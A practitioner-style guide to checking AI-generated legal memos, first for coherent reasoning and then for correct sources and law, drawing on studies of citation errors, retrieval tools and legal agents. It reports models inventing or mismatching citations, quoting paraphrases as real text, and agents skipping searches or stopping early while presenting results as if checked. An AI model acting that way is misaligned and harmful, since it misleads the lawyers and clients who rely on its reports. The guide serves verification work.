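# Checking AI-generated legal analysis before relying on it: reasonableness first, then correctness

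## What is checked, and why in two stages

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write much of the legal analysis that lawyers read. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose within a year from 14% to 26% in 2025, and organisation-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026. The best-known failures involve citations to cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers over a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had made up, and a database of similar incidents now has over 2,200 entries.

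An AI-generated legal analysis can cite invented cases, which a lawyer can catch by looking them up. It can also cite a real statute that does not govern the dispute, or start from good law and draw a conclusion that does not follow. The lawyer therefore has to check both whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the facts, sources and law are correct. Checking the reasoning first is a way to organise the work and has no official standing.

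### How a model writes legal text

According to the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), public chatbots output the combination of words that the model predicts to be most likely, and do not answer from authoritative databases. In training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well how a very large body of text continues. Given a user's request, the trained model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment (a token), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It generates a sentence of advice and the citation after it in the same way. Citations have a very regular form (two parties, a year, a volume, a page), so a model can write one that looks right whether or not the case exists.

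A model's weights stay fixed after training, so they do not reflect later amendments to statutes. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one reason a model alone falls short in legal work.

Many recent models also work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, but users see little of it, so a lawyer can check only the finished document. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on human rights cases. The model used on average between about 1,700 and 3,550 tokens per case for internal reasoning and returned almost none of it as readable text.

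Retrieval gives the model real legal text to work from and gives the lawyer sources to open. A typical system splits a collection of judgments and statutes into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the user's question, then finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input.

However, closeness in meaning is different from legal force. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives the example of an item in Article 150 of the Brazilian Constitution that names religious entities and temples. The item states no rule on its own, because the prohibition and the public bodies it binds are in the clauses above it. A search for similar wording can return the item without those clauses, or a section that parliament has since replaced. De Martim argues that retrieval therefore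 shifts the typical error from invented sources to real sources that are out of date or out of context. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no measurements of his own.

### The parts of a legal analysis

A legal analysis, whether written by a person or a machine, has a question, a rule of law, an application of the rule to the facts, and a conclusion. It also cites authorities (statutes, judgments and other sources) for its statements of law. Law examiners look for much the same things. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), seven experts from a Japanese law faculty graded model-written answers on issue identification, legal analysis, application of law to facts, logical structure and clarity.

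In an invented example, a buyer in India contracted in 2021 to buy land, and the seller has not completed the sale. The buyer wants specific performance, a court order that compels the seller to complete it. The buyer's lawyer asks a language model whether the court will grant the order, and the model returns a short memo.

The memo's rule is that specific performance is a discretionary remedy, which a court may refuse even to a buyer who has proved the contract, and that hardship to the seller is a ground for refusing it. The memo applies the rule by finding that completion would cause this seller hardship, and concludes that the court may refuse the order. It cites several real Indian judgments, all from before 2018.

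A proposition is a statement of fact or law in the memo that a reader could verify separately. "The parties made the contract in 2021" is a proposition of fact, and "specific performance is discretionary" is a proposition of law. When a memo cites a judgment for a proposition of law, the relevant part of the judgment is its holding, which is what the court decided on the point before it, not its other remarks.

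### Two checks and four combinations

The reasonableness check tests whether the analysis answers the question, is internally consistent and reaches a conclusion that follows from its premises. The reviewer takes the premises as given for now, and needs only the question and the memo.

The correctness check tests whether each proposition in the analysis is true by comparing it with the case record, the cited sources and the law in force.

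The law in force has to be on that list beside the cited sources because a reviewer who opens every cited source and confirms every quotation may still miss something the model left out. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, which are visible on the page, from errors of omission, such as a controlling judgment the model missed, which nothing in the output reveals. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do.

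Legal theory has a similar division. The survey *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025) distinguishes between the internal justification of a legal decision, which uses a syllogism to get from premises to conclusion, and its external justification, which gives the grounds for the premises.

An analysis can pass both checks, either one alone, or neither. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) illustrates all four combinations with one case. A person has lost a federal civil suit against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and wants to know how long they have to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure ordinarily allows 30 days in civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the federal government or one of its agencies is a party.

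| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The Department is a federal agency; the rules give 60 days when an agency is a party; so the client has 60 days. | This is a civil appeal; the rules give 30 days for civil appeals; so the client has 30 days. |
| Not reasonable | The Department is a federal agency; appeals have deadlines; so the client has 60 days. | The Department is a federal agency; the rules give 60 days when an agency is a party; so the client has 30 days. |

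The correctness check covers every proposition, not just the conclusion. A memo that reaches the right answer from a false premise fails the check, because an opponent can attack the premise and because the same premise may give a wrong answer on the next set of facts. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, found many such answers. They gave five models 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, with the relevant law supplied, and examined the steps as well as the final choice. GPT-4o picked the right option 73.7% of the time but did so without a faulty step only 44.5% of the time. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o did the marking, so the percentages don't show how often current systems make this kind of error, though any of them still can.

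Reasonableness and correctness need separate checks because good reasoning is not a dependable sign of a right answer. In a study by Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4 predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of freedom of expression, and gave its reasons. Three senior law students rated those reasons against the Court's own across 22 cases. The model's reasoning scored 3.95 out of 5 for comprehensiveness with no guidance on method, and 4.45 with an expert's step-by-step description of the proper method. The guidance did not raise accuracy, which was 82% without it and 77% with it. A program that answered "violation" every time would also have scored 77%.

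Those two accuracy figures differ by one case, so the study cannot rule out a modest link between good reasoning and right answers. Predicting a court's decision is also a looser test than stating the law accurately, since a prediction can be wrong on a point where reasonable judges differ. Even so, the study gives lawyers no basis for inferring that a well-built argument is accurate.

Analysis is dangerous when it is reasonable but wrong, because nothing in it prompts the reader to stop, as a contradiction would. The 30-day answer is an example. It cites a real rule about civil appeals, and its conclusion follows from that rule. Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that it would pass a check for whether the source exists and a check for whether the source is on topic. The error appears only when somebody asks which rule governs an appeal against a federal agency. The harm depends on when the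 client asks. On the tenth day, the wrong answer only makes them hurry, but on the fortieth it leads them to abandon an appeal that is still open.

*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) compares plausible but wrong legal analysis to a logic error in software, where a program runs normally but produces a plausible wrong result, so people may not realise anything has gone wrong. It ranks verifying output as harder and more important than the other two problems it examines, the supply of usable legal texts and the labelling of documents. Users can generally see when documents are missing, but a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, and a busy lawyer who used the model to save time may not spend that time checking.

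A reader can tell from the Indian memo alone which row of the table it belongs in, but not which column.

### Why reasonableness comes first

The most obvious reason to check reasonableness first is that it takes less work. A reviewer can do it at a desk with two documents. Checking correctness means opening each authority, finding the passage, reading enough of the judgment to know what it held, and searching for later law. This is laborious even for a machine. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check one excerpt from a brief for bad citations. Checking reasonableness first can save a reviewer from doing all that work on a memo that answers the wrong question.

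A draft rejected at this stage may still have a correct conclusion, which is why the table includes the third cell (not reasonable, yet correct). The reviewer has decided only that the draft should not be relied on, and the question goes back to the model or to a person for a fresh attempt.

The reasonableness check also produces the list of propositions to verify in the correctness check. To test whether a conclusion follows, the reviewer has to identify the premises, and writing them down creates the list. The list shows which propositions the conclusion depends on and which could be removed without weakening it, so the reviewer knows where to spend the most time.

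There is some evidence that such a list helps. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), presents a tool that splits an AI-written answer about a contract into separate points for marking. When legal experts graded 150 answers whole, on a five-point scale, their agreement on correctness was 0.77. When they marked the answers point by point, it was 0.88. The grading scale also changed, so the list may not explain all of the increase. Agreement on relevance was almost the same with both methods (0.53 and 0.54), which suggests that lawyers differ over what properly answers a question even when the answer is split into points. Part of the reasonableness check is therefore a matter of judgement, although the check takes little effort.

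The same paper has the nearest thing to direct evidence on the order in which lawyers work. In it, four practising lawyers, from juniors to those five years past qualification, describe how they review another lawyer's output. Lawyer 3 follows something close to the two-stage order. This lawyer reads the question and the answer, checks whether the answer directly addresses the question, and clicks through to the citations only if it does. The lawyer then runs a keyword search of the contract for anything the answer has missed.

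The other three lawyers work differently. Lawyer 1 compares the answer with the contract sentence by sentence from the start, and Lawyer 4 clicks into each citation first and checks consistency later. Lawyer 2 described checking that the answer includes all the key elements, for instance all five exceptions if the source lists five. Enguehard and colleagues put factual correctness before relevance when they summarise the interviews. So one of the four lawyers supports checking reasonableness first, and the sample is too small to show what is usual. All four were also talking largely about documents that lie open beside the answer, where looking at the source takes one click. Reading the answer first saves more time when the source is a line of judgments in a database.

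The CAUL OER Collective's *Evaluating and Refining Outputs*, a chapter in an Australian open textbook on generative AI for legal practice, also puts accuracy first. It lists cross-referencing with authoritative sources as the first technique and a consistency check as the second. It gives no reason for this order and says practitioners can adapt the techniques to the task and its risks. Its suggested workflow includes a first-pass review for apparent errors before any of these techniques, which leaves room for an early reading like Lawyer 3's.

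One part of the correctness check is quick enough to do before anything else. Searching for a case name in a legal database shows within moments whether the case exists, and a single invented authority may be enough to reject the draft. This argument for starting with the sources does not extend to reading the judgments or tracing later changes in the law, which make up most of the work. A separate worry is that reviewers may check correctness less carefully once they have judged a memo reasonable, though the lawyer who signs the filing is responsible for it either way.

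## How errors differ from one AI system to another

Different AI systems make different errors, so a reviewer can save time on the correctness check by knowing which errors to expect from the system that wrote the memo. A chatbot that writes without looking up sources may cite a judgment that does not exist. A research tool connected to a legal database rarely does that, but it may state the opposite of what a real judgment decided.

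Studies of these errors define "hallucination" differently. Some count only citations that match no real source, while others also count real sources that don't support the statement beside them, so a rate of 1% in one study can't be compared directly with a rate of 33% in another.

### A chatbot without search

A chatbot without search predicts its citations like any other text, so its typical error is a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist, or one that joins the name of one case to the volume and page of another. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 995 F.2d 348, the reference for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, is attached to a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, an error that a reader who knows neither case won't notice.

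In June 2026 the same researchers, at Princeton, reported how often this happened across eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They collected court filings that contained AI-invented citations, worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them, and gave each model the same 92 prompts. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees, describes her finances, and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The models produced over 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked these up in CourtListener, a free database of US judgments, and in Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and reference did not match.

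About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations failed this test. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance. If each citation fails independently, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing a bad one at the GPT-4o rate and about 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. The newer models also put more citations in each document and chose more obscure cases. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had themselves been cited over 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. A lawyer is less likely to recognise an obscure case or notice that its name is wrong.

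The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so everyday requests may produce fewer bad citations. But the count leaves out real cases that the model misdescribed, so it is a lower bound on total citation errors.

The closest measurement of models newer than GPT-5.1 is *NitiBench+* (2026), which tested 33 models on Thai legal questions and checked whether each statute section they cited exists. Answering from memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of their citations. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%, and a version with extra legal training still invented 11.1%. Most of the invented citations across the 33 models named a law that is not in the Thai statute book, and two small models produced most of those. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a "legal" label doesn't guarantee reliable citations.

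The 0.2% figure probably does not apply to case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, older models got 14.8% of their statute references and 66.9% of their precedent references wrong, counting both wrong identifiers and quotations that contradicted the source. A country has far fewer statutes than judgments, and lawyers quote the statutes far more often, so each statute appears many more times in a model's training data. Every model in the study had a lower error rate when given the text of the relevant law.

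An invented citation may also appear late in a document that starts well. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, offer a mathematical account of how this could happen. They reduce a language model to a single component that can output four kinds of content: neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled legal question, or a falsehood. Each kind is a short list of numbers, and at every step the component outputs whichever kind scores highest against a weighted average of the text so far. With the numbers they chose, each passage of correct law adds 0.64 (before weighting) to the score for more correct law and 0.72 to the score for a falsehood. The score for a falsehood starts lower but rises faster, and after six correct passages the component outputs a falsehood.

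Different numbers would move that turning point or remove it. The paper does not test a commercial chatbot, so it offers only a hypothesis about real systems. If that hypothesis is even partly right, checking the first few citations in a brief and trusting the rest is a poor method.

### A research tool with retrieval

A tool with retrieval can fetch the wrong document, misread the right one, or add something from the model's memory that no fetched document contains. In each case the page shows a working link to a real source. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might cite a case to show that the state's courts are split, but the case would not support that claim.

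AI tools can also get quotations wrong. Jeffrey Ehrlich, a California appellate specialist, warns that a tool can put its own paraphrase of a real judgment inside quotation marks. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents* (2026), he describes four kinds of invention and argues that retrieval deals only with the easiest to catch, the case that does not exist.

The best-known measurement of such tools is now dated, but its method is still useful. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three commercial products in spring 2024, when vendors were advertising hallucination-free citations. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered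 the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They marked every answer by hand, and a separate marker who had not seen their marks agreed with 85.4% of them in a sample of 48.

Magesh and colleagues judged separately whether an answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. For example, it is correct to say that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, does not support that claim. They called a response accurate if it met both criteria, and hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that did not support its claims. They called it incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without sources.

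| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | over 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | over 1 in 6 |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Fetched the wrong documents | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Relied on a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Misread or reasoned badly from a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |

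The causes overlap, so the columns do not add up to 100%. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did from memory.

Lexis+ AI's errors most often began with the search. In answering a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Westlaw's tool usually found relevant documents but misread them. One of its answers misstated *Robers v. United States*, claiming that the Supreme Court had treated a lender's recovery of collateral as a return of part of the loan money, when the Court had held the opposite. Lawyers using Lexis+ AI should have checked that its sources were on the right subject, and those using Westlaw's tool should have read the holdings of the cases it cited.

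The Westlaw tool sometimes made a different kind of error, stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations in a second step and dropped any that Westlaw flags as bad law. If they are right, a sentence without a citation in an otherwise well-cited answer deserves extra suspicion.

The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates aren't estimates of how often the tools fail in ordinary use. The products were also changing during the study. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

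Later tests cover different tools or tasks, so they don't show whether these products have improved. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested features of Westlaw and Lexis that survey the law of all fifty US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieval followed by writing.) Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%. A program that always said "yes" would have scored 50%.

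The two products failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's product found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For instance, it cited unrelated sections of Alaska's code for a power that Alaska's statutes do not grant. Lexis's "yes" answers were right 69% of the time, but it found only 29% of the laws. When asked about the same power, it omitted Alabama, which does have such a law. A reviewer can catch a wrong "yes" by reading the cited section, but has no citation to check when the product omits a law.

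Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. Members of the team had also built a competing tool, which came first with 83%.

In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI reported better results in *VLAIR*, which compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 US research questions. Alexi said in a press release that it scored 80% for accuracy against 71% for the lawyers. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the legal products led on citing authority, but in several cases they gave no answer, for technical reasons or because they lacked the documents. The test doesn't show how the biggest products perform, because it included none of the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider pointed out in *Vals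 AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

Changing the search method can matter as much as changing the model, so a firm can't infer how a tool will behave from the name of its model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested four models, each with two search methods, on questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. They split every answer into separate claims and looked for any that the reference material contradicted or did not support. On data protection, GPT-5 made at least one such claim in 20.1% of its answers with a keyword search and in 36.2% with a search by meaning. GPT-4 showed the reverse, with 30.9% for the keyword search and 20.1% for the search by meaning.

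Their figures also show how a low error rate per claim can add up. Only 1.5% of the claims from GPT-5 with keyword search were bad, but its answers contained about 18 claims on average, so one answer in five had a problem.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that a US federal court dealt in October 2026 with filings that relied on statements from a Westlaw AI tool. The person who wrote the filings admitted to not having checked those statements.

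### An agent that searches in many steps

An agent is a program in which the model chooses each action, such as running a search, opening a judgment or making a note, and when to stop. A simple retrieval tool searches once before it answers, whereas an agent can follow up on what it finds. But an agent can also make a mistake at any step and carry it into later ones.

Sometimes the agent does not search at all. When *NitiBench+* gave its models a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations. Several small models rarely or never used the tool, and invented up to 23.8% of the sections they cited. They made the same kinds of errors as a chatbot without search, but a user would have believed that they had searched.

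Agents may also stop too soon. There is little direct evidence on agents that write legal memos, but Liu and colleagues logged the actions of agents that check citations. One running on GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of runs, sometimes after repeating searches that had already failed. It occasionally returned its results before checking every citation. A second search with slightly different wording could also make it treat a quotation it had already confirmed as doubtful.

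An early error can also be hard to remove. Ehrlich describes a project in which another AI tool had introduced the false statement that the Supreme Court had agreed to review a key case. He corrected it, but it reappeared in the model's output in session after session, along with the claim that he had missed the biggest issue in the motion. He eventually had to start a fresh chat with no access to the project's history. An agent that rereads its own notes has the same weakness as the chatbot he was using.

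The finished memo usually shows none of this. A sentence such as "no later decision has questioned this rule" may mean that the agent searched thoroughly and found nothing, that one search failed, or that the agent ran out of steps. The reviewer needs the search log to tell which happened. If the tool keeps no log, the sentence is only a reason to search for later decisions.

### A model asked only to edit a draft

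A model asked to shorten or clarify a draft writes the whole document again, token by token, using the old version as a guide, so any detail can change. Editing is therefore riskier than it seems, even though the lawyer has already done the research.

Ehrlich calls this factual drift. In his experience, a model may swap the plaintiff and the defendant, or change a date, a contract price, a witness's occupation or the stage the case has reached. The altered details read as smoothly as the originals, and the model does not flag them. The model may also comment on an earlier draft when the lawyer has just uploaded a new one.

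He describes only his own experience as a practitioner and gives no error rate. The error is easy to look for, though, because the correct text already exists. A word processor's comparison function will show every change between the two drafts, including those the lawyer did not ask for. Checking the citations will not help much, since a changed contract price, for example, has no citation.

### Building a failure profile

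Published error rates rarely match the product and version a lawyer is using and the area of law they are working in. A failure profile supplies the missing information. It is a written record of which errors a given system makes, on which tasks and how often. A firm can build one in an afternoon or two from questions it has already answered.

The questions should have known answers and resemble the firm's real work. Closed matters are a good source, because someone has already done the research. Some questions should turn on a recent change in the law, where a model's training data and older judgments would both give the wrong answer. Others should contain a false premise, to see whether the system corrects it. Magesh and colleagues, for example, asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The tools they tested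 handled false premises fairly well. Das and colleagues, however, found high error rates on such questions in a set they drafted by hand, so it is worth testing each system.

The answer key needs checking too. Afane and colleagues used one compiled by US Department of Labor lawyers, who spend over six months a year on it. When the researchers investigated apparent errors by their own tool, they found many laws that the lawyers had missed, and the tool's score rose from 83% to 92%. They did not recheck the Westlaw and Lexis answers in the same way, so those products' scores may also be too low. If the system and the key disagree, someone should check the source before marking the system wrong.

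An incomplete database can also distort the scoring. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) scored the same answers to 100 Ukrainian legal questions against two databases. 15–21% of the citations looked invented when checked against the sparse database, compared with about 1% or less against the fuller one. A citation that does not appear in a free database may still be real.

Scoring should record the type of error as well as the total. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a source supports a legal claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, date, forum and stage of the case, has the right legal status, and actually backs the statement. A source can exist and still fail on any of these. An invented profile of a research tool, based on 50 questions, might look like this, with each cell giving the number of answers that contained the error:

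| Error | Settled law (20 questions) | Recent changes (15) | False premises (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source does not exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source does not support the statement | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Source supports it but does not apply | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed a controlling source | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Accepted the false premise | – | – | 2 |

A lawyer with this profile would spend little time confirming that cases exist and much more time searching for later law. For a system that edits drafts, the rows would cover changes to names, dates, amounts and procedural facts, and the known answer would be the original draft.

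The test needs repeating after each update to the model or its search system. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o in the Princeton experiment, which shows that a newer model can be worse at a particular task, and vendors may change a product without announcing it. Some of the questions should be new each time, since a vendor could have fixed the specific errors an earlier test exposed without fixing their cause.

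### How much a small test can show

The first row of the invented profile has no errors in 50 answers, but the tool may still invent a source sometimes. If it does so in a share *p* of its answers, the chance that *n* independent answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

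For 50 clean answers the bound is 3/50, or 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean answers. The same arithmetic applies to citations. A model with GPT-4o's error rate of 1.23% would produce 50 independent citations with no errors about 54% of the time, so a clean run of that length does little to show whether a system is that good or much better.

Results for a single type of question are even weaker evidence. None of the 15 answers on recent changes cited an invented source, but the upper bound on the error rate for that group alone is about 18%. The rule covers only results with no errors, so it can't be used for the four answers in the same column that relied on inapplicable law. Four out of 15 is 27%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The lawyer can use this result to decide where to look for errors, but not to compare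 two products that made four and three of them.

The answers also have to be independent. Fifty citations in one memo don't count as 50 trials, because one bad search can make several of them wrong, and asking one question 50 times mostly tests the system on that question. If the firm's real work is harder than its test questions, the bound is too optimistic even if the arithmetic is correct. After an update, the count restarts at zero because the clean answers came from the old version.

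## First stage: testing whether the reasoning holds together

To check a memo for reasonableness, the reviewer has to break the argument into its parts and see whether they support the conclusion. Reading the memo through is not enough. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the brief, read it before filing, but he told the court that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors, as Judge Castel recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Text from a language model nearly always flows, so that kind of reading finds little.

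### The procedure

1. Write the question in one sentence, without copying the memo's version of it, and see whether the conclusion answers it.
2. For each rule in the memo, list its elements (the things a party must show for the rule to apply), the facts that the memo applies to each element, and the conclusion it draws.
3. Mark every element that the memo never applies, every fact it never uses, every term whose meaning shifts, every contradiction, and every conclusion that is stronger than its premises.
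4. Write the best argument against the conclusion and see whether the conclusion survives it.
5. Change one decisive fact. Work out from the memo's own rule what should happen to the conclusion, then see whether it does happen.

In the invented Indian example, the buyer's lawyer asked whether the court would order the seller to complete the sale. Suppose the lawyer also told the model that a bank has approved a loan for the price, that the buyer has twice written to the seller asking to complete the sale, and that the seller's family lives on the land and has no other home.

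The CAUL OER Collective's textbook chapter suggests reading a document in reverse, starting with the conclusion, because contradictions are then easier to spot. The memo's conclusion, that the court may refuse the order, answers the question, though less definitely than a client would like. A memo about how much the seller owes in damages would have failed at this point, and the reviewer could have stopped checking.

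Besides the rules on discretion and hardship, the memo includes a rule that the buyer must prove readiness and willingness to perform the contract. The breakdown looks like this:

| Rule | Elements | Facts applied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer must be ready and willing to perform | Means to pay; intention to complete | None | None |
| The court has a discretion, even once the buyer has proved the contract | A proved contract | The 2021 contract | The court can choose |
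| Hardship to the seller is a ground for refusal | Completion would cause hardship | The family would lose its only home | The court may refuse |

The first row is half empty because the memo introduces the requirement of readiness and willingness, then moves on to hardship without applying it. The memo never mentions the loan or the letters, so the same gap shows up as an element never applied and as facts never used. Clients mention many things that don't matter, but leaving out a fact is a fault when one of the memo's own rules makes it relevant, as the readiness rule does here.

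The memo has none of the other faults in step 3, but small changes would introduce them. The meaning of "hardship" would shift if the memo defined it as losing a home and then applied it to a disappointing price. The memo would contradict itself if it treated the price as paid in one paragraph and unpaid in another. Its conclusion would be too strong if it predicted that the court *will* refuse, because a court with discretion to refuse may not use it.

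*Mata* has a real example of a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises. The dispute was about an airline passenger's injury, and his lawyers needed to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. According to Castel, ChatGPT wrote in its first answer that this depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, but then stated that a bankruptcy filing does pause the time limit. A reader could have noticed this gap in the reasoning without using a legal database.

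The Indian memo does not address the best argument against it, which is that the seller knew where his family lived when he signed, so he brought the hardship on himself. The memo's conclusion still holds because it says only that a court *may* refuse, but the reviewer should add the argument, particularly because they act for the buyer. The CAUL chapter recommends always asking the model for arguments on both sides. That is a useful supplement, though a reviewer who writes their own argument first is less likely to stop at the model's.

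To test the hardship rule, suppose the seller's family owns a second house nearby. Hardship is the memo's only ground for refusal, so the conclusion should change, and on the memo's reasoning it does. Now suppose instead that the bank turns down the loan and the buyer cannot pay. Under the memo's own rule, a buyer who is not ready to perform cannot get the order, whatever the seller's circumstances, so "may refuse" should become "must refuse". The memo's reasoning would not produce that change, because no step uses the buyer's finances. It also helps to change an irrelevant fact, such as the month of the contract, and check that the conclusion stays the same.

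The memo can be repaired by adding one paragraph. It would explain that the approved loan shows the buyer has the means to pay and the two letters show an intention to complete, so the buyer meets the requirement and the outcome depends on the court's discretion. The reviewer can write this paragraph or ask the model for it alone. Asking the model to correct the whole memo would risk introducing changes to the facts.

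With that paragraph added, the memo passes this stage. Its conclusion follows from its rules and facts, assuming those rules are current law. The correctness check will test that assumption.

### Faults that researchers have found

The memo's gap is a common type of error. Mishra and colleagues, whose study of civil procedure questions separated right answers from sound ones, first built a set of error categories by hand. Human evaluators read 120 answers from four models, containing about 537 steps, and kept adding categories until no new kind of error appeared. They ended up with three kinds of faulty premise:

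- A *misinterpretation* gets the rule or the situation wrong, leaves out part of the material, or applies a rule incompletely. The Indian memo's treatment of readiness belongs here.
- An *irrelevant premise* may be true but does not help to answer the question.
- A *factual hallucination*, in their usage, contradicts the facts of the scenario or adds invented ones.

Misinterpretation was by far the most common error, appearing in about 96% of the answers that drew a conclusion from a false premise. In one question, a student, Marla, has gone to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans after it. US law treats people as domiciled where they live and intend to remain indefinitely. Many models placed Marla's domicile in Montana because the course would end. But "indefinitely" in this rule means without a fixed plan to leave, and the models in effect treated it as "permanently".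 A reviewer checking for shifts in definition would find this error by comparing the rule with its application.

Much of each answer restated material from the question, and the errors were concentrated in the fewer steps where the model drew a new inference. A reviewer should therefore spend most of their time on the point where the memo applies a rule to facts. The study's percentages are out of date, but its categories are still a useful checklist.

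Newer models have struggled when an argument has several layers. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on distinguishing a case from a precedent, which is how lawyers argue that an earlier decision should not control the present one. They generated artificial trade-secret disputes, each with four facts that favoured one side or the other, and used a rule-based program to work out the right answers. Each task had 253 examples.

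Suppose a company won the precedent case partly because it had made the defendant sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company in the current case has no such agreement. This difference is called a distinction. The defendant can emphasise it if nothing else in the current case shows that the company protected its secret. The company can downplay it if it protected the secret another way, such as by locking the documents away. A distinction is significant if the defendant can emphasise it and the company cannot downplay it.

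In tests by Zhang and colleagues, every model found all the distinctions every time. When asked whether a party could emphasise or downplay a particular distinction, the five models that reason before answering were right between 65% and 92% of the time. When the models had to list all the significant distinctions, accuracy fell to between 11% and 34%, with one wrong item making the whole list wrong. In one example, gpt-oss-120b listed a distinction as significant because it had overlooked a fact in the precedent that supported the same point. A reviewer can check for this error by asking, for each difference a memo relies on, whether another fact serves the same purpose.

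The study also gives a reason not to treat long reasoning as a sign of care. On the emphasise-or-downplay task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens of reasoning when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. The model may reason longer on harder examples and still get them wrong, so this does not show that long reasoning causes errors. Reasoning clearly helped overall. One version of Qwen3 scored 79% on the same task with intermediate reasoning, while its counterpart without it scored 30%. All of these disputes were lists of coded facts in one area of law, so accuracy on an ordinary written memo could be higher or lower.

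Raina and colleagues looked at written analysis of real disputes and found that GPT-5.4 usually had the right structure but thin content. The European Court of Human Rights tests a restriction on expression in four steps: whether the state interfered, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Even without guidance, the model covered nearly all the steps, though the student raters found the lawfulness step missing in about a tenth of cases. The more serious faults were vague conclusions where the Court was firm, too much reliance on national courts' decisions, and shallow treatment of whether the restriction was necessary.

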